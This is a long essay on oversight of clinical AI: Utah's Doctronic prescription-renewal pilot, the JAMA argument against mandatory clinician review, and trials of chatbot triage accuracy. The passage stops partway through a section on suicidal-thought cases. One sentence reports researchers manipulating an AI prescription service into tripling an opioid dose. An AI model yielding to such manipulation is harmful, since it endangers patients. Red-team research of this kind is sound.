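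The man who has taken lisinopril for six years could use the service. He would confirm his identity, confirm that he is in Utah, and name the drug. The software would look up his prescription history and ask about side effects and changes in his health. It could then recommend the same dose for another 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer him to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes controlled substances, injectables, and drugs for pain or ADHD. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, a temporary price that it says may fall. The company has a financial reason to want the reviews to end, because $4 pays for little of a doctor's time. At $150 an hour, for example, a two-minute review costs $5.

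Utah plans to reduce review of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals in three phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from its licensing division and its AI office. In phase one, a physician reviews and approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the renewal goes out first and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, clinicians check a random sample, so most renewals would go unchecked. The letter does not say how many cases each phase needs or what share will be sampled. Early reports differed on how much doctors were involved. Becker's described renewals "without physician involvement" but added that doctors were reviewing the first 250 in each class of medication, after which the AI would handle that class autonomously. Under the state's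 plan, some review would continue after those 250.

The letter was a reply to the Utah Medical Licensing Board's request to suspend the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) dates that request to March, but the board's letter is dated 20 April. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision, complained that they had learned of the programme only after it was live, and wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals in advance.

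The state refused the next day. It said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that some of their safeguards had been added. It reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested in a footnote that members had bypassed the open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. It also invited the board to look at the pilot's data.

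In phase one, a physician authorized every refill, which was roughly what the board wanted. The board's stronger complaint was about what would happen later. The state's reply that a physician reviews everything does not address that complaint, because the pilot is meant to test whether that review can stop.

### What the pilot has found

*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), published in October by the Hungarian news site Origo, gave figures from the programme's first months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 28% of cases, it requested more information, such as a laboratory test. Doctors thought this caution was justified 69% of the time and excessive 31%.

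For every 1,000 requests, this means the AI would have sent pharmacies about 65 renewals that a doctor would not have approved as they stood. It also held up about 87 patients unnecessarily, in the doctors' opinion. Some of the 65 may have been harmless disagreements. The state says it examines each disagreement and scores it for risk, and those scores would be more informative than the agreement rate.

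These results look much worse than the 99.2% agreement that Doctronic reported to regulators before the launch, but that figure came from the company's own review, which compared treatment plans in 500 urgent care cases. Success at deciding how to treat a new complaint is weak evidence of success at deciding whether a six-year-old prescription is still safe.

Utah has set more specific requirements for other companies. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests handled by Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, before the company can move to the next stage. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short if Utah applied the same standard and calculated agreement the same way.

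In October the state also let Nolla Health prescribe eight acne creams and gels to patients who have never had them before. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician will review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Reviews for the next 400 patients will follow weekly, and after that a physician will check at least 10% once a month. Some of the confusion about Doctronic may come from mixing up these programmes, whose terms differ:

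| Company | What the AI may do | Review before release | Review after release | Sampled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | First 250 renewals in each drug class, by press accounts | Yes, number of cases not stated | Random sample, share not stated |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
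| Nolla Health | Prescribe eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10%, monthly |

In July, Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October, Origo reported that doctors were still approving every renewal, so the pilot was apparently still in phase one nine months after it started. HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list. If the trial lasts a year, Utah will have to decide around January 2027 whether to extend it.

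### Objections from people who like the idea

Bressman wants AI to be licensed, but he is one of the sharpest critics of Utah's pilot. He compares the pilot to the early days of American medicine, when training varied widely and anyone could sell a remedy. In 1910 the Flexner Report exposed how poor many medical schools were, and the reforms that followed gave every state board a similar set of national requirements to rely on. No such requirements exist for AI. He worries that companies will define their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them, and study the results only after patients have used the product.

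Utah can fairly reply that it is studying the results while doctors still check everything. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* page also lists physicians and other clinicians who review proposals and help set standards of evidence. The state seems to have taken some of the licensing board's criticism seriously. Nolla met the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. But it is still a problem if 50 states each set their own standard, because a company could start in whichever state requires the least. An opinion piece in STAT News (2026) counted at least 47 states considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI, and Doctronic has already held talks with several other states.

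Another weakness is the small number of supervised cases. The shortest supervised period that any of the ten states required of NPs in 2019 was 1,040 hours, in which an NP seeing two patients an hour would treat about 2,000 people. Utah lets an AI start prescribing acne creams without prior review after 100 patients. Renewing prescriptions and prescribing acne creams are far simpler than an NP's work, which justifies a shorter period, but a few hundred cases can reveal only fairly common mistakes.

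In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the journal that published the proposal by Bressman and colleagues, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal "a clever thought experiment". They agree that licensing is more flexible than the current rules, but think the proposal leaves important details unresolved. They expect that some central regulation will remain necessary, because somebody still has to test each model for its particular dangers before patients use it. Bressman and colleagues largely accept this, since their proposal relies on a federal board or the FDA for that test. The editorial also asks who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions, and whether anyone could build a licensing body with enough expertise. The second question is harder to answer. Medical boards know how to investigate a doctor who prescribes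 carelessly, but few of their members could work out why a model began to ignore back pain after an update, so the boards would need money to hire engineers.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, considers most of Doctronic's 190 drugs low risk but warns that one approval tends to lead quickly to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. Utah went from letting AI renew old prescriptions to letting it issue new ones in nine months. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots from the same week, one for refills and one in which AI assigns diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and plans their exercises. Supporters would say that a staged licence is meant to allow expansion, and that each new pilot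 starts again with a clinician checking everything. That is a good answer as long as the state is willing to stop pilots with poor results. Utah has removed two drugs from a list but has not yet had to decide whether an AI has failed.

Licensing would also miss most of the people who now ask chatbots for medical advice, unless the law required general-purpose chatbots to have a licence too. The Cicero Institute argues that people will use AI for their health whatever legislators do, so states should bring it inside the healthcare system, where someone is accountable for it. But this would help the woman with the sore back only if she chose the licensed service on a Saturday evening, and perhaps paid for it, even though the chatbot already on her phone would answer at once.

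## The case against requiring human review

Some opponents of mandatory review worry about access. They say that for many people, the alternative to an unchecked chatbot is no help at all. This argument could hold even if chatbots gave worse advice than nurse practitioners. Others worry about accuracy, and argue that once AI is better than clinicians at a task, letting a clinician overrule it will make the results worse, which could be true even if everybody had a doctor.

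### When the alternative is nothing

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, and author of *A Giant Leap*, a book on AI in healthcare, encourages patients to use chatbots. In March 2026 he said in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. He also said that AI does not replace a doctor, so his remark supports letting people ask chatbots much more strongly than it supports dropping review where clinicians are available.

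In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician argues that most Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing". The physician, who had recently joined a company that uses AI to widen access to care, describes patients who run out of an essential drug and can't get a refill, or whose urinary infection spreads to a kidney because nobody treated it promptly. The physician opposes a New York bill that would treat clinical AI as practising medicine without a licence, but still wants strict regulation, and notes that researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose.

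The blog post *Bottom of License* extends the argument to people who do have a doctor. Hospitals like doctors to work at the "top" of their licence, on things only a doctor can do. At the bottom are tasks that only just require a licence by law, such as ordering screening tests, renewing prescriptions, adjusting doses in simple cases and making basic diagnoses. Other clinic staff already do much of this under standing orders. *Bottom of License* proposes letting patients do it themselves with AI, and asks whether prescribing yourself a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, is any riskier than taking out a car loan. Both can cause serious harm, though rarely, and for loans we rely on clear terms and a credit check.

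This argument is fairly persuasive for statins, but less so for the woman with the burning and the sore back. She could have a bladder infection, which belongs at the lowest level of the licence, or a kidney infection, which doesn't, and somebody has to work out which it is before anyone knows which rule applies. A lender also loses money when it misjudges a borrower, whereas a chatbot company may never learn that it missed a kidney infection.

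The access argument also depends on what patients would have done without the chatbot. People who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a visit might have done nothing. But the 14% of recent users in West Health's poll who skipped a provider would otherwise have seen one. A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer. Without the chatbot, the woman might have kept worrying and called an advice line, but its advice to wait until Monday gave her a reason to stop worrying.

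Rajiva Gupta, an internist in Gurgaon, says in the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. Requiring review wouldn't help these people if no clinician were available to do it. But if a government could count an unchecked chatbot as care, it would have less reason to pay for clinics.

Access is mainly an argument against review before release, because that is what makes patients wait. Review after release and sampled review would both let the woman have her answer on Saturday evening. Both still cost money, but reviewing one conversation in twenty would add little to the price of each answer.

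### The argument that checkers make care worse

JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, published the accuracy argument in August 2026 as an opinion essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who also co-wrote one of the proposals to license autonomous AI; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla; and his father, Vinod Khosla. Their reasoning, with the steps about the law spelled out, runs as follows:

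1. AI alone already matches or outperforms physicians alone at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. The gap will probably widen.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, people who can correct it make the results worse.
3. So once AI is consistently better at one of these tasks, AI with a clinician who can overrule it will give worse care than AI alone.
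4. The law should not require a step that makes care worse.
5. So the law should not require a clinician to review AI's work on that task.

In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel explained the second step by supposing that AI is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who checks 1,000 of its answers would then have one mistake to find. If she corrects it but wrongly changes two other answers, there are now two wrong answers instead of one. Her review could still be worthwhile if she caught a missed kidney infection and her two mistakes sent patients to urgent care unnecessarily.

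The conclusion applies only to tasks at which AI is consistently better, and the authors don't claim that AI is already better at every task. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

Two of the authors have a direct financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI. Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that, for now, Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. These would cost Curai less if the law let AI handle more of them. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating,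 not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with its own healthcare companies. It also criticizes JAMA's press release for calling the essay a "peer-reviewed study".

Physicians have an opposing interest, since AI that works alone could take some of their work. Neither interest shows that anyone is wrong. But the essay depends on choices about which studies to count, and readers would have more reason to trust those choices if a group with no stake in the answer had made them.

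### What the authors counted

The essay opens by describing a review of all articles on AI in medicine published since 1 January 2024, which taken literally would mean many thousands. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply to Wachter's criticisms in which Emanuel and Baker-Butler describe the review more narrowly, as covering articles that compare physicians with AI. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), puts the number in the hundreds. That figure is too vague to show how many comparisons AI won or how many the review left out.

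Some of the results they cite favour AI by a wide margin. The figures below come from epocrates, Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026):

| System | Cases | AI alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | 159 simulated consultations | Drew out the complaint well in 97%; treated appropriately in 90% | 50%; 37% |
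| OpenAI's o3 | 377 complex cases | Ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system | 56 difficult cases | Right about four times as often as physicians, at $2,396 a case | $2,963 a case |
| AI at Cedars-Sinai | 461 real patient visits | Best treatment advice in 77.1% | 67.1% |

Only the last row comes from ordinary visits by real patients. The physicians in Microsoft's comparison were also at a disadvantage because they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The review also cites a randomised trial from 2023, before the period it covers, in which patients with type 2 diabetes reached the right insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, against more than 56 days under standard care.

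The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found physicians doing as well as AI or better, for instance in cases with unusual features. They set aside a large analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. There is some justification for this, since a newer model will probably beat physicians if an older one did, but an older model's failure is weak evidence about newer ones. However, the authors are then partly predicting how new models would do in studies that nobody has run.

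The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes a later system, MIRA, that had to gather more of the information itself. Researchers gave it emergency department records from a public dataset, and a second AI played each patient. MIRA chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. In 311 cases it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists. Urinary infections were among its weaker areas, where it was right 77.6% of the time.

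### Does a checker make better AI worse?

The second premise matters most for checking, but the evidence for it is weaker. Medical Economics reports that the authors rely on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, but as many as 86 may not have been.

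A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies concluded that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. This is a reason to doubt that checkers help, though the teams did not necessarily do worse than AI alone. Gupta describes an analysis of 52 studies, apparently the same one, in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. Clinicians may therefore have good reason to use AI even if adding a clinician does little to improve on AI alone.

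Most of these experiments are probably weaker evidence about checkers than the essay suggests. A doctor who works through a case with AI makes her own diagnosis and decides what to do with its answer, whereas a checker starts with a finished recommendation and looks for a reason to stop it. Checkers could be told to change an answer only when they can point to a fact the chatbot missed, which would prevent many bad corrections but also some good ones.

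One proposed explanation for part of the harm is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among experts. Physicians are also expected to lose skills as they rely on AI, as some doctors who perform colonoscopies with its help already have. Medical Economics adds the example of chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while the chatbot had only what the woman typed, and she had already explained away the most important piece of information.

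Nicholson Price, a law professor, predicts the opposite mistake. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises his argument that clinicians will keep trusting AI too much because of automation bias, and that rushed clinics leave them little time to look carefully. Trusting AI too much and wrongly overruling it both weaken the case for checking. A checker who approves everything wastes money and gives false reassurance, but doesn't turn right answers into wrong ones. The essay's second premise holds only if the checker overrules the AI fairly often and is wrong when she does.

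### Clean cases and messy patients

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI in medicine, responded that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies didn't examine real-world medicine. The AMA's John Whyte made a similar objection and added that some of the studies contradict the essay. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, was more sympathetic. He thinks it entirely possible that AI will make some decisions better than most doctors and that doctors who override it will do harm. He plays down the conflicts of interest because, he says, many JAMA authors profit from what they recommend. He also sees little value in arguing about what AI might do in the future.

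A reader commenting under Prasad's post attacks the evidence in much more detail. The commenter complains that one trial had only sixteen patients in each group and that the argument relies far too much on six written vignettes. Their important objection is that in every study where AI beats physicians, an expert had already assembled the case, checked it and removed the errors. A physician reviewing the AI's answer to such a case has no false or missing information to find, so she can only agree with the answer or make it worse.

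This would explain why physicians add so little in these studies without implying that they would add little in a clinic. A vignette about the woman would probably say "painful urination and flank pain", but she told the chatbot that her back was sore, probably from moving a sofa. The commenter cites an experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their outputs. Her explanation about the sofa could mislead a chatbot in the same way, and a careful checker could ask about it.

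The commenter also cites a study of 2,400 real patients' records in which models did far worse once they had to gather the information themselves. That study tested older models, and MIRA has since done well at a similar task. But MIRA's patient was another AI that answered from the medical record, so it was unlikely to hide a symptom out of embarrassment, forget one or blame one on the wrong cause.

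In the reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer the objection about tidy cases. Critics had pointed to an Oxford study in which people often failed to get the right answer from a chatbot. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were acting out somebody else's illness from a written description. One participant read that the patient had "the worst headache" of their life and typed that it was a bad headache. A real patient, they say, would have told the chatbot how bad it was. Their criticism of the method is fair, but their claim about real patients is a guess. People do play down their own symptoms, and they can't stress a detail if they don't know it matters.

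Their stronger evidence is the study that K Health funded at Cedars-Sinai. The AI interviewed real patients, and physicians who could see its recommendations still gave worse ones. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, apparently discussing the same study, points out that the visits were for simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The physicians were also treating the patients themselves, with access to the AI's recommendations but not the job of checking them.

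### Better answers and healthier patients

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a hospital physician, doubts that the studies in that essay measure the right thing. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by measuring processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test. Ranji says they learned that a better score often doesn't mean healthier patients. Most of the studies in the essay also score processes: the history, the list of diagnoses, the choice of test. He points to a Kenyan trial in which AI improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures.

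This is a serious problem for the first premise. If the chatbot correctly prescribes an antibiotic that the woman can't afford, its answer gets full marks even though she stays ill. But by the same standard, people who want a clinician to approve everything would have to show that patients recover better when a clinician has checked the answer, not just that clinicians catch errors on paper.

The AMA's objection is broader. Whyte told Axios that medicine is "an art" and that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't practicing it. On LinkedIn he wrote that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but "medicine is not a collection of tasks". Under the AMA's August framework, physicians are responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting each decision to the patient's circumstances and goals. An 84-year-old with cancer may prefer six good months at home to a year of treatment, and a model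 that always picks the guideline's first choice could get every answer right and still give her care she doesn't want.

Wachter makes a related argument by comparing doctors with doormen. In TecnoAndroid's account, people expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but expensive buildings still employ them because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Wachter agrees with the essay that AI will often do better when someone has supplied the right facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way, but he thinks it gives too little weight to everything else doctors do for patients.

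Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They say that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions are prescribed drugs that specialists consider inappropriate for their age. They compare keeping physicians in charge to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which by their figures kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. But Waymo's cars have driven millions of miles on public roads, and AI working alone has no comparable record with patients.

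The doorman argument is a good reason to keep doctors, but it gives little support for requiring a checker. A clinician who approves drafts in a queue judges whether the diagnosis and treatment are right, which is work that, according to the essay, AI will soon do better alone. She doesn't comfort patients or help them decide what they want. Prasad suggests that the personal side of cancer care doesn't always need an oncologist, and imagines AI working with a local oncology nurse who visits patients at home.

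### Getting the missing evidence

Emanuel told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he blames on a lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment. Regulators want evidence before they let AI work alone, but some of that evidence can come only from letting it work alone.

Part of the second premise can be tested without that risk. In Utah, doctors have been reviewing every renewal that Doctronic's AI recommends, and they disagreed with 9% of its approvals. A panel of independent physicians could judge those cases without knowing which decision was the AI's, and track what happened to the patients. If the panel mostly sided with the AI, that would be good evidence that the reviewers were making renewals worse. The panel would also need a sample of cases where the AI and the reviewers agreed, to find errors that both had missed.

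Some doctors oppose relying on clinician review. In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without giving patients a reliable safeguard. In their example, an endocrinologist sees a thyroid nodule that looks harmless, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. She can accept the warning and perhaps put the patient through an unnecessary biopsy, or she can overrule it, write down her reasons, and take the blame if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

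Five questions divide the people who want a clinician to approve every recommendation, those who would license AI in stages, and those who oppose mandatory review. How do patients fare when they rely on a chatbot alone? Do clinicians who check its answers fix more mistakes than they introduce? How much does the checking cost, and how much delay does it add? Who is qualified to do it, and does that include nurse practitioners? Who is responsible for the harm when a wrong recommendation gets through?

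## How patients fare when they rely on a chatbot alone

Chatbots do well when researchers give them a complete written case and mark the answer. Those marks are a poor guide to how real patients will fare, because patients leave things out, misread the reply or ignore it. In a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, chatbots given ten written cases directly listed a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who consulted the same chatbots about the same cases named one at most about a third of the time.

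### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered.

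The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the chatbots with no participant involved.

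| Chatbot | Listed a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Whichever chatbot they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of its answers, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups. All four groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. Overall they were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

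The chatbots made no detectable difference on level of care, which matters more because a patient who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind still sees a doctor there. This doesn't contradict Wachter's remark that a chatbot's advice is much better than nothing, since the control group had the internet. But almost everyone who has a chatbot also has a search engine, so the trial's comparison is closer to the choice people face.

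### What people left out and chatbots didn't ask

The chatbots often failed to mention a relevant condition because participants had not given them all the facts. When given the whole scenario, they almost always listed one, but in conversation with participants they did so only about two-thirds of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16, the participant's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, and got narrow answers.

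The rest of the drop in accuracy came after the chatbots replied. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and participants then wrote down 1.33, of which 39% were right. Participants were therefore barely better than someone picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A list of possible conditions helps doctors because they know how to tell them apart, but these participants mostly could not. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

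In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. Two participants described the case to GPT-4o in very similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. The other left that out, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room.

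The chatbot had some reason to answer the two messages differently, although Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were so alike. A sudden onset is one of the main signs that distinguish a bleed from a migraine. The chatbot's mistake was to recommend rest without asking how quickly the headache had started. Even without that fact, a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis, which is also an emergency. A doctor would have asked about the onset, and the participant could have answered from the page.

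The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the real people. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios real people found hard. Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients because it is cheap and nobody can get hurt, and this result is a reason to discount the scores from those tests.

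### How much the trial shows about newer chatbots

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and every chatbot they tested is now well out of date. They describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models could do, but say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or just widen the gap between the knowledge in the model and what the user gets from it.

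Giving chatbots more medical knowledge would not help patients much by itself, because the 2024 models already listed a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the facts. To help more, newer chatbots would have to ask better questions and be clearer about which possibility matters most. Both improvements are plausible, but exam scores don't measure either.

As Emanuel and Baker-Butler pointed out, the participants were also acting. They earned £2.25 each and had little reason to keep asking questions. Real patients have more at stake and can answer questions the script doesn't cover. They may also be frightened or in pain, which the trial didn't capture. It would be useful to repeat the trial with current chatbots and people who are really ill, with a nurse available to step in.

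### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer product without any patients. ChatGPT Health is the part of ChatGPT that OpenAI built for health questions. The team, led from Mount Sinai in New York, started testing it on 9 January 2026, two days after its launch.

Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians independently rated the urgency of each case on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The team then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it contained a remark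 that might sway the answer, such as a false reassurance. This made 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, for a total of 960 answers.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, which was the result that made the news. Of the patients who could safely have stayed at home, it advised 65% to see a doctor. It did best on cases that needed a doctor within days or weeks.

The 52% comes from only two scenarios, which Ramaswamy and colleagues describe in their supplement. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers. It under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes, in only 5 of 32. The team later added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those answers. Across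 all six scenarios, it under-triaged in 17% of answers. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often it would fail in real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

One of the journal's reviewers made the same complaint, pointing out that asthma accounted for most of the failures and that 16 versions of a case are not 16 separate tests if changing the patient's race or gender hardly affects the answer.

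ChatGPT Health's handling of an asthma case is still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, and in one version had a blood test suggesting that the lungs were starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often recognised that the situation was unstable, but then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It justified the wait by the absence of the most obvious danger signs, noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences and wasn't straining the neck muscles to breathe.

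The test also included a kidney infection that caused pain in the side and a fever after painful urination. The physicians accepted either of the two most urgent levels for this and 11 other scenarios. ChatGPT Health chose one of those levels in 382 of its 384 answers to these scenarios. So it would very probably have told the woman with the sore back to see someone soon if she had reported a fever and hadn't mentioned the sofa.

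Her remark about the sofa resembles the remarks that the team inserted to sway the answers. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13% of answers when the message included such a remark and in 3% when it didn't. In clear-cut cases, the remarks had no significant effect. This is useful but indirect evidence on whether a chatbot goes along with what a patient wants to believe. A single remark is a mild test, because a worried or stubborn patient can repeat the same explanation for half an hour.

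### OpenAI's reply and a replication

OpenAI replied, according to Medical Economics, that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations with several turns and had so far released it to a limited number of users. The first point is a fair criticism, because the researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to answer from a single message, pick one letter, and choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first. But a conversation makes the advice safer only if the chatbot asks for the missing fact, and the Oxford participants weren't helped much by being able to talk to their chatbots for as long as they liked.

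Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI also says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That is a weak defence here, because the study tested advice on how urgently to seek care. Emergency referrals are also one of the main themes of HealthBench, OpenAI's own set of health tests. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, doesn't want the product withdrawn. He told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because so many people have limited access to care.

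Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health did better on their tidy cases than it would with real patients, who give vaguer and less complete descriptions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the result depended on the test's format. They gave the original 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region.

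With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged the emergency cases in 17% of their answers, all on the asthma case without test results. The researchers then rewrote the cases as ordinary messages from patients, keeping every fact, and let the models reply in their own words. The under-triage rate rose to 50%, but every under-triaged answer told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no same-day level, so the scorers put these answers under "within 24 to 48 hours". When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

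In a separate experiment on a different asthma case, the answer format mattered even more. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the wrong letter all 25 times, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could write freely. Two other models showed nearly as large a gap. Both Claude models were right every time in either format.

These results make the 52% figure an unreliable measure of how dangerous chatbots are, but they don't show that the advice is safe. Whether "get seen today" is good enough for someone with worsening asthma depends on the time and place. On a Tuesday morning the patient might get to a clinic within the hour, but on a Saturday night they might find no clinic open and go to bed. The replication also can't show whether vaguer descriptions make the advice worse, because its ordinary-sounding messages still contained every fact in the original.

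### Suicidal thoughts and psychiatric emergencies

ChatGPT Health can show a message directing a user to crisis support. Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed that this message appeared in all 16 answers to a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, but in none of the 16 when they added laboratory results to the same case. A reviewer asked whether this happened elsewhere, so the team tested five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven.

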